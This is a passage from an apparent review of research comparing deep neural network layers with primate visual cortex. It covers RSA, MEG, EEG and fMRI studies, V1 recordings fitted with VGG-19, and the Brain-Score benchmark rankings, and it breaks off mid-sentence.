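The fMRI regressions fit a separate set of weights for each voxel, so they don't show whether any layer resembles an area without fitted weights. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) tested this with RSA in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They used 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, half animate (faces and bodies of people and animals) and half inanimate. They compared 37 model representations, including HMAX, many hand-designed computer-vision features and every layer of AlexNet, with fMRI from four people and single-neuron recordings from two macaques, which saw 92 of the pictures.

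They scored the models with Kendall's τ, which is based on comparing two pairs of images at a time. It is the share of comparisons in which the brain and the model agree about which pair is more alike, minus the share in which they disagree. Scores on this scale run lower than ordinary correlations. For human IT, the researchers estimated that a perfect model would score between 0.26 and 0.48, given the noise and the differences between the four people. They could not make this estimate for the macaques because they had only two.

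| AlexNet layer | Human IT | Macaque IT | Human early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

In both people and macaques, layer 2 fits early visual cortex best and layer 7 fits IT best. The order is coarser than in the regression study because the pictures covered only 2.9 degrees at the centre of gaze, where fMRI could not separate V1, V2 and V3. Layer 8, which contains one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, matches IT much less well than layer 7. IT therefore represents more than a list of categories, as the category-label control in Yamins and colleagues' macaque study also indicated.

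Layer 7 still fell short of the ceiling for human IT, mainly because it weighted category distinctions differently. In IT, animate and inanimate objects produce clearly separate patterns, as do faces and bodies. Layer 7 separated these groups less strongly than IT did, but separated human from animal faces, and natural from artificial objects, more strongly. RSA does not reweight a layer's units, so this imbalance lowers the score even where the layer contains the right distinctions.

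Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte improved the match to human IT in two steps. They first used 884 other pictures to train three linear classifiers on layer 7, which separated animate from inanimate objects, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. The output of the animate/inanimate classifier alone scored 0.25 on human IT, slightly above the whole of layer 7. They then combined the eight layers and the three classifier outputs using eleven weights, which they fitted to human IT on 88 pictures at a time and tested on the other eight. The combination scored 0.38 on human IT, within the range for a perfect model, and 0.40 on macaque IT, although they had not fitted the weights to macaque data.

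The same two steps did not help the older models. A plain combination of 27 of them scored 0.17 on human IT, and the reweighted version scored 0.13. Reweighting can only bring out distinctions that a model already contains. AlexNet contained the information needed to imitate IT, though no single layer had it in the same proportions as IT. The researchers' phrase "fully explains" for the final model needs caution, because quite different models could score within the range from 0.26 to 0.48.

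The paper concludes that training on labelled images is probably necessary for a match to IT, but its comparison cannot establish this. AlexNet differed from the models that did not learn from labels in depth, size and its 1.2 million training images, as well as in its use of labels. The two older models that did learn from labels were trained on 884 images. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* later examined training and reweighting separately in nine networks.

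### Layer order in time

If the ventral stream works in stages, the match should also move to deeper layers in the milliseconds after an image appears. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Fifteen people looked at 118 photographs of everyday objects during MEG and again in an fMRI scanner. The network was an eight-layer design like AlexNet, trained on 683 object categories.

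For every millisecond, the researchers trained a classifier to tell each pair of photographs apart from the MEG signal, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two photographs. They then used RSA to measure how well each layer matched the brain over time and to test whether deeper layers reached their best match later. The matches peaked between about 100 and 160 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, and deeper layers tended to peak later (correlation between layer number and peak time = 0.35, *p* = 0.0007).

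That figure averages two different patterns. Deeper layers clearly peaked later among the last four layers, but the relation among the first four was weak and slightly reversed. The MEG data therefore support the order in the upper half of the network but provide little evidence about the lower half.

Cichy and colleagues also tested other versions of the same design. One trained to recognise scenes gave a correlation of 0.44, not significantly different from the object network's. Versions trained on randomly assigned labels or on noise images showed no order. In an untrained version the order was reversed (−0.6), though this network also matched the brain signals to some degree. The team concludes that the design alone produces some similarity and that training on real categories produces the order. But the networks trained on random labels or noise performed at chance on real categories,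 so they only show what happens when training teaches nothing useful about objects. Training on something other than categories might still produce the order.

The fMRI half of the study tested disks of cortex, 9 millimetres in radius, across the whole brain surface. Shallow layers matched only the occipital lobe, while deep layers matched regions further forward, in both the ventral stream and the parietal lobe. The parietal lobe belongs to the dorsal stream, which textbooks link mainly to location and action, so a good match to a deep layer is not unique to the ventral stream.

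*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages on the scalp, and reports a score for every layer. The recordings came from ten people who saw 16,540 photographs four times each and another 200 photographs 80 times each. The team fitted a regression from each layer to the signals at 17 electrodes over the back of the head, and scored the layer by its highest average correlation at any moment.

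All six convolutional networks scored highest in their early layers. AlexNet peaked at its second pooling stage (*r* = 0.654), VGG16 at its second pooling stage (0.646) and ResNet-50 at its second block (0.653). Scores then fell towards the last layers. CORnet-S, whose stages are named after visual areas, peaked at its V2 stage and scored lower at its IT stage.

This is weak evidence against the match between deep layers and high areas, because the scoring rule favours early vision. The EEG correlations were strongest at the electrodes over the occipital lobe, shortly after the photograph appeared, and a score that keeps only the best moment will mostly reflect that first response. EEG also cannot separate IT from neighbouring areas the way electrodes inside the brain can. The study shows that early layers match the strongest part of the scalp signal.

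The convolutional design seems more likely than category training to explain why deep layers lose brain-like information, because these layers keep less and less of where things are in the image. Baghel and colleagues suggest that training on categories compresses the information, but MoCo, a ResNet-50 in their study that was trained without labels, showed the same decline. Results from two transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and let every patch draw on all the others, also favor the design explanation. One of them, DINOv2, scored about 0.45 at its best layer when the researchers kept a single summary vector, and 0.66 when they kept a separate vector for each patch.

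### A depth map of the whole cortex

*Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) extended best-layer assignment beyond the visual areas. The study used fMRI data from eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes, recorded at 7 tesla, a stronger field than most scanners use. It divided each hemisphere into 180 regions and used RSA to compare every region with every layer of 37 networks. All the networks were transformers, some trained on images and some on text, so the study tests whether the gradient extends beyond convolutional networks.

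For the image networks, the best-fitting layer was shallow at the back of the brain and deeper towards the front, through the side of the temporal lobe and into parts of prefrontal cortex. This map is the same kind of evidence as the 2014 assignments, but it uses more people and more images and covers far more cortex.

The full curves behind the map are more informative. Regions in early visual cortex matched the shallowest layers best, and the match fell with depth. For regions on the outer side of the brain, near areas that respond to bodies and movement, the match improved up to the deepest layers. Regions on the underside of the temporal lobe, which respond to scenes, matched many layers about equally well, so their curves have no clear peak even though the map gives each region one best depth. The two routes in the title are these scene regions and the outer regions. This split suggests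 that the visual system branches beyond its early areas, whereas a list of layers has only one order.

The text networks, which received a caption instead of the picture, matched mainly the outer regions, where they matched better than the image networks. Their scores rose quickly over the first layers and then levelled off, with no gradient across the cortex. The same regions stood out in two other data sets, but the full two-route pattern appeared only with images rich in scenes and people.

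Another test on fMRI data found no gradient. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* fitted a linear mapping from brain activity to a layer of VGG16, fed the result into the network at that layer, and used the remaining layers to classify the object. With data from two human studies, classification of new images was most accurate when the brain signal entered at a late layer, and this held for every region, including V1. The test measures which layer's activity a brain signal can usefully replace, and a signal that enters late passes through fewer layers where errors can arise. This finding does not overturn the regression results, but it shows that "V1 corresponds to an early layer" is a statement about shared variance, and that other reasonable definitions of correspondence give a different answer.

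### What fMRI blurs and electrodes do not

A voxel in the 2014 study has a volume of about 10 cubic millimetres. The patches of V4 neurons that prefer curves are less than a millimetre across, so one voxel can average over several patches with different preferences. A V4 voxel that best fits layer 3 might contain neurons that all fit layer 3, or a mixture of neurons that fit layers 2 and 5. Electrode recordings can distinguish these cases. Because each voxel is an average, the best-fitting layer could vary more between neurons in an area than it does between voxels.

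fMRI also blurs time. *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* points out that the signal builds up over several seconds, while the activity in V1 and IT changes within hundreds of milliseconds as feedback arrives. One fMRI pattern can therefore mix simple and complex activity from different moments of the same trial. The peaks that Cichy and colleagues found 60 milliseconds apart would all fall inside a single fMRI measurement. So would the early and late parts of the IT response, which convolutional networks predict very unevenly according to Kar's recordings.

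Electrodes provide this precision but cover less of the brain. Studies that use them find the same order. *Brain2GAN* repeated the best-layer assignment on single microelectrode units in the primate brain and again found early layers matched to early areas and deeper layers to later ones. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, compared a network's layers with recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains. In the gamma band, the fast part of the electrical signal, the order of the layers followed the order of the areas.

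## V1: why an intermediate layer fits better than the first

The fMRI studies placed V1 at about the second of eight layers, but recordings from single V1 neurons gave a different result. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested all sixteen convolutional layers of VGG-19 against macaque V1. The fifth layer, conv3_1, predicted the neurons' responses best, and the first layer predicted them poorly. Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the networks' filters and the size at which researchers present the images. The rest may reflect a real property of V1.

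### Recording from V1 and fitting each layer

Two macaques kept their gaze on a small dot while a 32-channel probe recorded from neurons through the full depth of V1. The monkeys saw 1,450 greyscale photographs from ImageNet and four textures made from each, for a total of 7,250 images. The textures kept some of a photograph's statistics but scrambled its layout. The crudest ones matched the photograph only over tiny patches and looked close to noise. Each image covered 2 degrees around the neurons' receptive fields and stayed on the screen for 60 milliseconds before the next replaced it. The researchers counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, early enough to exclude most feedback. They isolated 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the response.

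For each neuron and each layer, the researchers fitted

*r*(*x*) = exp(*w*·Φ(*x*) + *b*)

where *x* is the image, Φ(*x*) the layer's activations, *w* the neuron's weights, *b* a constant and *r* the predicted firing rate. This is linear predictivity with an exponential at the end, which keeps the predicted rate above zero. They fitted the models on 80% of the images and scored them on the rest.

A neuron's readout from conv3_1 has 25,600 weights, more than four times the number of training images. The researchers therefore added three penalties: one pushes most weights to zero, one makes the weights of neighbouring positions similar, and one concentrates the weights on a few feature maps. Removing all three lowered the score from 52% to 33%. With them, 20 of the layer's 256 feature maps accounted for 82% of the readout on average.

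The score is the share of explainable variance that the model predicts, averaged over neurons. V1 responses to such brief images vary so much between showings of the same image that the image accounted for only 28.5% of a neuron's variance on average. A score of 51.6% therefore corresponds to roughly 15% of the total variance in single responses.

### VGG-19 against older models of V1

The first layer of VGG-19 explained 31% of the explainable variance. This share rose with every layer up to conv3_1 and then fell steadily. The table compares these two layers with the other models that Cadena and colleagues fitted to the same neurons.

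| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then an exponential | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, layer 1 | 31% |
| One-layer network fitted to the V1 recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filter bank | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the V1 recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, layer 5 (conv3_1) | 51.6% |

The Gabor filter bank implements the textbook account of V1 to predict responses to photographs. It has edge filters at eight angles, three sizes and three spatial frequencies (how closely the light and dark bars are spaced). Each filter has a partner shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The regression uses both filters' outputs, which behave like simple cells, and the sum of the squared outputs, which behaves like a complex cell because it barely changes when an edge moves slightly.

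The networks beat all earlier filter banks by a statistically significant margin, which the paper's abstract emphasises, but the margin was only six points, and the Gabor bank reached 88% of the best network layer's score. Going from a single linear filter to the Gabor bank added 29 points, so most of the improvement over the simplest model came from ideas neuroscientists already had in the 1980s.

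It isn't clear what accounts for the extra six points. Cadena and colleagues showed artificial edge patterns to their fitted networks to find each neuron's tuning, then checked for which kinds of neuron the networks improved most on the Gabor bank. The improvement was no larger for complex cells than for simple ones, or for sharply tuned neurons than for broadly tuned ones. They suggest that the Gabor bank lacks a general computation such as divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down a neuron's response. They could not test this because they had no model of normalisation that could predict responses to natural images.

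Models fitted on any one type of image, including the noise-like textures, predicted responses to all the other types about equally well. The match between conv3_1 and V1 therefore seems to depend on local patterns rather than on the objects in the photographs. The VGG-19 model did as well with a fifth of the images as with all of them, so more recordings would not help it much. It still left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained, probably because V1 neurons compute something that conv3_1 does not provide.

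### Receptive-field size and the scale of the images

In the main analysis, 35 pixels corresponded to one degree of the monkey's visual field. VGG-19's filters are 3 by 3 pixels, so a unit in its first layer covered less than a tenth of a degree. A conv3_1 unit covered 24 pixels, or about 0.7 degrees, roughly the size that Cadena and colleagues expected for V1 neurons at this distance from the centre of gaze.

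The first layer would predict V1 poorly even if its filters were exactly the right kind but too small. A regression can cover a larger receptive field by adding up small units that lie side by side, but each unit applies its own threshold before the regression adds them. A complex cell combines the squared outputs of filters that span its whole receptive field, which a weighted sum of tiny edge detectors approximates poorly. The sum also needs far more weights, which are harder to estimate from a few thousand images.

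The researchers had to choose the scale of 35 pixels per degree, because VGG-19 receives images in pixels and does not specify how many pixels make a degree. The larger the image, the fewer degrees each unit's receptive field covers. To see how much the scale mattered, Cadena and colleagues repeated the analysis with the images at 0.67 and 1.5 times their original size. The table shows the receptive field widths in degrees, calculated from the filter sizes and these three scales.

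| VGG-19 layer | Width in pixels | Image at 0.67 | Original | Image at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_1 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| conv3_1 | 24 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| conv3_2 | 32 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 1.70 | 1.14 | 0.76 |

If only receptive field size mattered, the best layer at each scale would be the one closest to 0.7 degrees. That is conv2_2 for the reduced image, conv3_1 for the original, and conv3_2 or conv3_3 for the enlarged one. The best layer did move in this direction. conv3_1 at the original scale still had the highest score overall, which Cadena and colleagues take as evidence that its features are the best for V1. But conv2_2 on the reduced image scored only slightly lower, with one layer and one pooling stage fewer. The claim that layer 5 of VGG-19 (conv3_1) corresponds to V1 therefore holds only for images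 of a certain size.

*How many non-linear computations are required for CNNs* (2022) tested the same recordings with other networks and image sizes. In AlexNet, the first convolutional layer, whose filters are 11 pixels wide, predicted V1 best. In VGG-19, the best layer moved steadily lower as the images got smaller. A modified AlexNet matched VGG-19's performance after only a few nonlinear steps. The networks still predicted V1 better than Gabor filters, the textbook model, but these results weaken the claim that V1 must lie many nonlinear steps away from the image.

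### How many stages V1 needs

A network seems to need something like pooling, not just a single layer of filters, to imitate V1's complex cells. In VGG-19, conv3_1 is the first layer after the second pooling stage, so its units, unlike those in the first layer, already tolerate small shifts of an edge.

The image also passes through several layers of neurons in the retina, and then through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, before it reaches V1. Many cells at both stages respond to a spot that is lighter or darker than its surroundings. VGG-19 starts from raw pixels, so its early layers have to do some of this processing. Cadena and colleagues count V1 as the third stage of the visual system and suggest that the earliest network layers might fit the retina and thalamus better than V1. This is a guess, since they did not record from either.

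The number of layers in a network is a poor measure of the number of stages in the brain, because how much a layer computes depends on its design. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, fitted small networks directly to the 166 neurons of the 2019 study. Networks with two convolutional layers predicted 56% of the explainable variance, and networks with four did no better. They calculated that the model based on conv3_1 reached 50%. The first-layer filters in the small networks are 25 pixels wide, about the width that VGG-19 reaches only after five layers and two pooling stages.

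Du and colleagues then reduced the first layer to 16 filters, which became edge detectors and centre-surround spots. The second layer needed about 320 feature maps to model all the neurons together, but a separate model for each neuron needed only seven on average and predicted just as well. They predict that the first layer of their model resembles responses in the thalamus. If so, V1 would combine a small set of inputs in many ways, doing more than the classical filter bank but much less than the first five layers of VGG-19.

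### AlexNet and a scale fitted to each site

Cadena and colleagues used one scale at a time for all the neurons. In *Neural encoding with affine feature response transforms*, Le, Kimman and colleagues (2025) instead fitted the scale separately for each recording site. Their model learns each site's horizontal shift, vertical shift and zoom, which together select a square part of the image. It resizes this square to 16 by 16 pixels for AlexNet's first layer and 64 by 64 for its fifth, then predicts the site's response from a weighted sum of the layer's features.

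The data came from one macaque that viewed about 25,000 photographs of objects, including 100 shown 30 times each for testing. After Le and colleagues discarded unreliable channels, 667 sites remained: 374 in V1, 169 in V4 and 124 in IT. They compared AlexNet's first, second and fifth convolutional layers and assigned each site the layer with the highest correlation. The model predicted the responses better than a standard regression on the whole image, and the learned squares were larger for V4 and IT than for V1.

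Layer 1 matched V1 best, and deeper layers did better in higher areas. But layer 5 came surprisingly close to layer 1 in V1, and in each area the layer that was most often the best match was best for only about half of the sites. Le and colleagues suspect that the deeper layer's complex features overfit the simpler responses of V1 neurons. That might explain why layer 5 did worse than layer 1, but not why the gap was so small.

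The zoom probably explains the close result. When each site can have its own scale, a deep layer no longer has to be too coarse for V1, because the model can enlarge a small part of the image until it fills the layer's receptive field. Layer 5 also has several times as many feature maps as layer 1, so the regression has more features to choose from. Another reason not to read much into the close result is that the test set has only 100 images, which gives a correlation of 0.5 a standard error of about 0.075. Le and colleagues also mention no separate images for choosing the layer. For a single site, a small difference between layers could easily be chance.

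A larger set of recordings showed the same general order. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, recorded 8,794 units in V1, V2 and V4 of two macaques that viewed 1,000 natural scenes. Early convolutional layers predicted both V1 and V2 best, so the comparison does not separate these two areas. Intermediate layers predicted V4 best, and deep fully connected layers matched IT. The findings agree with both the AlexNet and the VGG-19 results if "early" covers roughly the first third of a network.

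### Hand-built models against trained networks

A May 2026 conference talk, *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026), challenged the idea that trained networks are the best models of V1. It compared a wide range of models with fMRI data from V1 voxels in eight people who had viewed the same 515 natural scenes. The models included the networks that match IT best, convolutional networks and transformers with strong recognition performance, networks built to resemble V1, and HMAX, the older hierarchical model from the 2014 macaque study.

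For each model, Mendki and colleagues chose the layer that best matched V1 on average across the eight people. They scored it with RSA, ridge regression and pairwise matching, which pairs single model units with single voxels and allows no weighted sums. The most modern networks were equal to HMAX or worse as models of V1, though they were better models of IT. HMAX ranked first on RSA. On pairwise matching it was indistinguishable from the best model, although an earlier abstract of *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* had ranked it first. Mendki and colleagues published these rankings without scores, so the size of HMAX's lead is unknown.

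HMAX has few layers to choose from, so the upward bias in best-layer scores probably worked against it.

HMAX applies edge filters at several angles and sizes and then takes the maximum over nearby positions, implementing Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple and complex cells. Its resemblance to V1 is expected because its designers built that account into it. It is more surprising that a decade of better networks has not matched V1 more closely. This can still be consistent with the 2019 finding that VGG-19 beat a Gabor bank. An early layer of a trained network may contain everything V1 computes along with much else. The regression that Cadena and colleagues used could rely on about 20 useful feature maps, while RSA also counts the others.

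Cadena and colleagues concluded that object categorisation is a very useful objective for modelling V1, even though V1 is an early, general-purpose area. Their data support this, because VGG-19 predicted V1 slightly better than their own network did, although only theirs was trained on V1 recordings. But recognition training seems to be one of several ways to arrive at V1-like features, so its usefulness for prediction doesn't show that it explains V1. HMAX and the Gabor bank contain no V1 features learned from recognition, Du and colleagues' two-layer networks learned only from neural responses, and even networks with random weights predict V1 to some degree.

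The training images matter as well as the task. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs to recognise objects, once on clear photographs only and once on a mixture of clear and strongly blurred ones. Training on the mixture improved predictions of macaque V1 responses in two sets of recordings, one of them from the 2019 study, even though the monkeys had seen only clear images. Predictions for V4 and IT did not change. Networks trained only on clear photographs responded most to very fine detail, and adding blurred ones shifted their strongest responses to coarser patterns. Because the task was the same, recognition alone does not determine how V1-like the early layers become.

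Some researchers now combine the two approaches. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler added hand-built components, including centre-surround responses and divisive normalisation, to a ResNet-50 that they trained on recognition, and obtained the best V1 result on Brain-Score at the time. They had noticed that the leading V1 models, though trained on heavily altered images, still missed properties of V1 that come from its circuitry. Networks fitted directly to neurons have the same problem. Researchers usually judge these networks by how well they predict responses to natural images. Prokop (2026), in *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex only partially predict results*, ran classical V1 experiments on them and found that they reproduced only some of the known results.

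## Brain-Score: ranking networks by their best layer for each area

The early studies each compared a few networks with one set of recordings, using their own images and scoring rules. In September 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues posted the first version of Brain-Score, which puts every network through the same test. Yamins and colleagues had found in 2014 that networks that recognise objects well also tend to predict IT well, and Brain-Score could show whether this still held. By 2018 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which a network's first choice of label is correct, had risen from AlexNet's 58% to as much as 85%.

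### How the 2018 version computes a score

The recordings came from 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites in two macaques, each with one electrode array in V4 and two in IT. Schrimpf and colleagues scored every candidate layer by linear predictivity on the 2,560 images that the monkeys saw. They reduced each layer to 1,000 principal components, the combinations of units that vary most, and then fitted a 25-component regression to predict each site's responses from these. A network's V4 score is the score of its best layer for V4, and its IT score is that of its best layer for IT. Its Brain-Score is the mean of these two scores and a behavioural score.

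Reducing each layer to 1,000 numbers keeps the regression manageable, but it could affect which layer scores highest. An early layer may have hundreds of thousands of units and a late one only a few thousand, so early layers probably lose more information.

The behavioural score measures whether a network and people find the same images difficult. On each trial, online volunteers saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The benchmark used 240 images of 24 kinds of object, and 1,472 people gave more than 300,000 responses. The researchers trained a classifier on the network's last layer before the category output, using 2,160 other images. If an image shows a dog and the other choice is a bear, the network's result is the classifier's probability for "dog" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "dog" and "bear".

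The researchers then subtracted the average difficulty of each pair of objects, so a network gets no credit for confusing dogs with bears more often than with zebras. The score is the correlation between the remaining image-by-image differences in difficulty for the network and those for people. A network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score, because people do make mistakes.

### The 2018 ranking

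Schrimpf and colleagues' main table covers 25 networks. The selection below includes the top-ranked networks, the best network for each area and some of the lowest-ranked networks.

| Network | Brain-Score | V4 | IT | Behaviour | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | .549 | .663 | .606 | .378 | 75.9% |
| CORnet-S | .544 | .650 | .600 | .382 | 74.7% |
| ResNet-101 | .542 | .653 | .585 | .389 | 77.0% |
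| Xception | .533 | .671 | .565 | .361 | 79.0% |
| PNASNet | .528 | .644 | .590 | .351 | 82.9% |
| VGG-19 | .525 | .672 | .566 | .338 | 71.1% |
| Best BaseNet | .500 | .652 | .592 | .256 | 47.6% |
| AlexNet | .488 | .631 | .589 | .245 | 57.7% |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | .454 | .641 | .542 | .180 | 57.5% |

DenseNet-169 had the highest overall score and the highest IT score. Its IT score came from the layer conv5_block16_concat, about halfway through its last block. VGG-19 had the highest V4 score, which came from its third pooling layer, block3_pool. Noise in the recordings limits scores to .892 for V4 and .817 for IT, and no network reached either limit.

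The 25 networks differ less in their neural scores than in their behavioural scores. V4 scores run from .613 to .672 and IT scores from .542 to .606, while behavioural scores run from .180 to .389. Because the Brain-Score is a plain average, differences in behavioural scores largely determine the ranking. DenseNet-169 leads AlexNet by .061 overall, and almost three quarters of that lead comes from behaviour. On IT alone they differ by only .017, although DenseNet-169 is far better at recognising objects. The best BaseNet, one of a family of small AlexNet-like networks built for comparison, labels fewer than half of the ImageNet photographs correctly but still ranks eighth on IT.

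The rankings for V4 and IT also disagree. VGG-19, Xception and VGG-16 took the top three places on V4, but all three were among the six lowest on IT. A network's neural fit therefore depends on the area being compared.

Among networks with an ImageNet accuracy below 70%, Brain-Score rose steeply with accuracy (*r* = 0.92). Above 70% the correlation was no longer significant, and PNASNet, the most accurate network, ranked thirteenth on Brain-Score. Many of the networks below 70% were BaseNets saved at various stages of training, so the strong correlation partly reflects the difference between half-trained and trained networks. The networks above 70% are all well trained and differ by only about 12 points in accuracy, so even a real trend would be hard to detect. The safest reading is that a network needs moderate accuracy before it predicts these areas well, and that further gains in accuracy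 improve its predictions little.

The scores are so close that the order of the networks could depend on the particular monkeys and images. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, tested this with new IT recordings. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.87 when two other monkeys saw some of the same images, but at only 0.57 when the images were 1,600 ordinary photographs. At 0.57, the two sets of scores share only about a third of their variance, so a gap of .01 between two networks on the original images is weak evidence of which would do better on others.

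### V1, V2 and layers fixed in advance

The first version of Brain-Score covered only V4 and IT. By 2020 it also had benchmarks for V1 and V2. These use recordings from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, made while macaques looked at 315 images of textures. Natural textures affect V2 much more than V1, so they help to tell the two areas apart.

*Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) describes a software interface that every model now has to follow. A model must take images as input and attempt the same tasks as the animals or people. Before scoring, modelers must specify which of its layers stands for which brain area. They must also specify how many of its units correspond to a degree of visual angle. This scale matters most for V1, where the best-fitting layer of VGG-19 changes with image size.

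The 2020 paper justifies these commitments by arguing that a hypothesis about the brain must be open to refutation. A poor result can count against a network only if its layer for each area is fixed, because otherwise researchers could choose a different layer for each new data set. Fixing the layers also lets researchers show the model new images and "record" from its V4, as they would with an animal, without choosing a layer again.

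For most networks, however, people still find the committed layer by searching. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) chose a layer for each area using the fully trained version of each network design, and kept it for copies trained on fewer images. They chose and scored the layers on the same recordings, which tends to inflate scores. To check this, they also tested the networks on Brain-Score's private data. The two sets of results correlated almost perfectly, so the inflation did not change which networks did better, though it may have raised all the scores by a similar amount.

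In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) choose each layer by cross-validation within the training images and keep the test images for the final score. They average the cross-validation results over all the subjects in a data set, so the chosen layer is the same for every subject and is not tailored to the quirks of one animal or person.

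### CORnet-S: a network with its areas built in

CORnet-S needs no search for the best layer for each area, because its designers assigned its stages to visual areas before training. It has four stages, named V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a simple classifier. Kubilius and colleagues objected to the usual networks because nobody can say in advance which of several hundred layers in a deep ResNet should correspond to V4, and because the ventral stream does not have hundreds of stages.

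The V1 stage of CORnet-S filters the image twice, with a pooling step in between. The V2, V4 and IT stages each apply a small set of convolutions, then feed the output back in as input and apply the same weights again. The V2 and IT stages run twice and the V4 stage four times. This recurrence gives the network more processing steps without adding layers. CORnet-S is 15 layers deep by its designers' count, and it labels 73.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, more than any similarly shallow network in their comparison.

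In the 2018 table, CORnet-S's V4 stage scored .650 and its IT stage .600, about as well as the best layers that a search found in much deeper networks. Matching them without a choice of layer is still an achievement, since the search gives the other networks a small advantage. However, the researchers did choose among time steps for CORnet-S, reporting the one at which each stage fitted best.

The 2019 paper gives CORnet-S a Brain-Score of .471 and describes its lead over the other networks as large. This score is not comparable with the 2018 score of .544 because it includes a fourth component, based on object solution times. An object solution time is when a classifier can first read an object's category from the IT response, and it is longer for some images than for others. The component is the correlation across images between the network's times and the monkeys' times. CORnet-S scored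 .25 on it, and every feedforward network scored 0 because a feedforward network gives one answer with no time course.

The recurrent network's large lead comes from the fourth component, response timing. Averaging its 2018 scores for V4, IT and behaviour with its timing score of .25 gives almost exactly its overall score of .471. DenseNet-169, with a 0 for timing, averages about .41, but it is slightly ahead on the three components that both versions share. Adding timing is reasonable because a model of vision should predict when IT responds as well as how strongly. But the lead shows that recurrence lets a network attempt a test that others cannot, not that it fits V4 or IT better.

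Kubilius and colleagues also changed one feature of CORnet-S at a time and measured the effect on its V4, IT and behavioural scores. A few steps of recurrence in each stage mattered most, and adding a fifth area did not help. They trained all the variants with the same settings, so some might have done better with different ones. Brain-Score also helped to shape the network it ranked, because they had used the benchmark as a guide while trying hundreds of designs and stopped training at the point where the score was highest, although accuracy later rose to 74.4%.

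### Do better recognisers fit IT worse?

The 2018 results showed that the link between accuracy and brain fit was weakening. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, argue that it has reversed. They plotted the scores of 104 networks on three IT data sets from the Brain-Score website against ImageNet accuracy and found that the newest and most accurate networks predicted IT worse than some older ones.

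Linsley and colleagues then repeated the test on recordings made for another purpose, from 95 neurons in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs but looked at each from many positions, 256 for one monkey and 49 for the other, so that a different part of the picture fell on the neurons' receptive fields each time. This gave a map of which parts of a photograph drive the neurons. The researchers fitted 135 networks to these maps with the Brain-Score regression and kept the best layer of each. The set included convolutional networks, transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained to resist distorted images. Again, the best fit that any network achieved at a given accuracy fell as accuracy rose.

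The maps suggest a reason. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany a face, but the units that fitted them best in the most accurate networks often responded strongly to the background. The background can help a network label a photograph, since a boat, for example, is usually on water, and training for higher accuracy may encourage networks to use it.

To test this, the team trained networks with a method called the neural harmonizer. People had marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. The method penalises a network during training when its answer depends on different parts of the image from those people marked. Six designs trained this way, old and new, predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the other networks and still recognised objects well. The designs are therefore probably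 not the main obstacle. The harmonized networks still explained only 50 to 60% of the variance.

Fourteen photographs per animal is a small sample, and the neurons came from face-selective patches, although ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge the problem with faces but note that the three Brain-Score data sets, which use other neurons, show the same trend. A more serious problem is that the ready-made networks they downloaded differ in design, size, training images and training method. Accuracy rose along with all of these, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy itself causes the worse fit.

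### What more scale adds

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They used six families of design, including ResNets, transformers and CORnet-S, and varied the size of the network and the number of training images separately. They divided every Brain-Score result by the highest score that the data allow and fitted curves to the results. For neural fit the curve is

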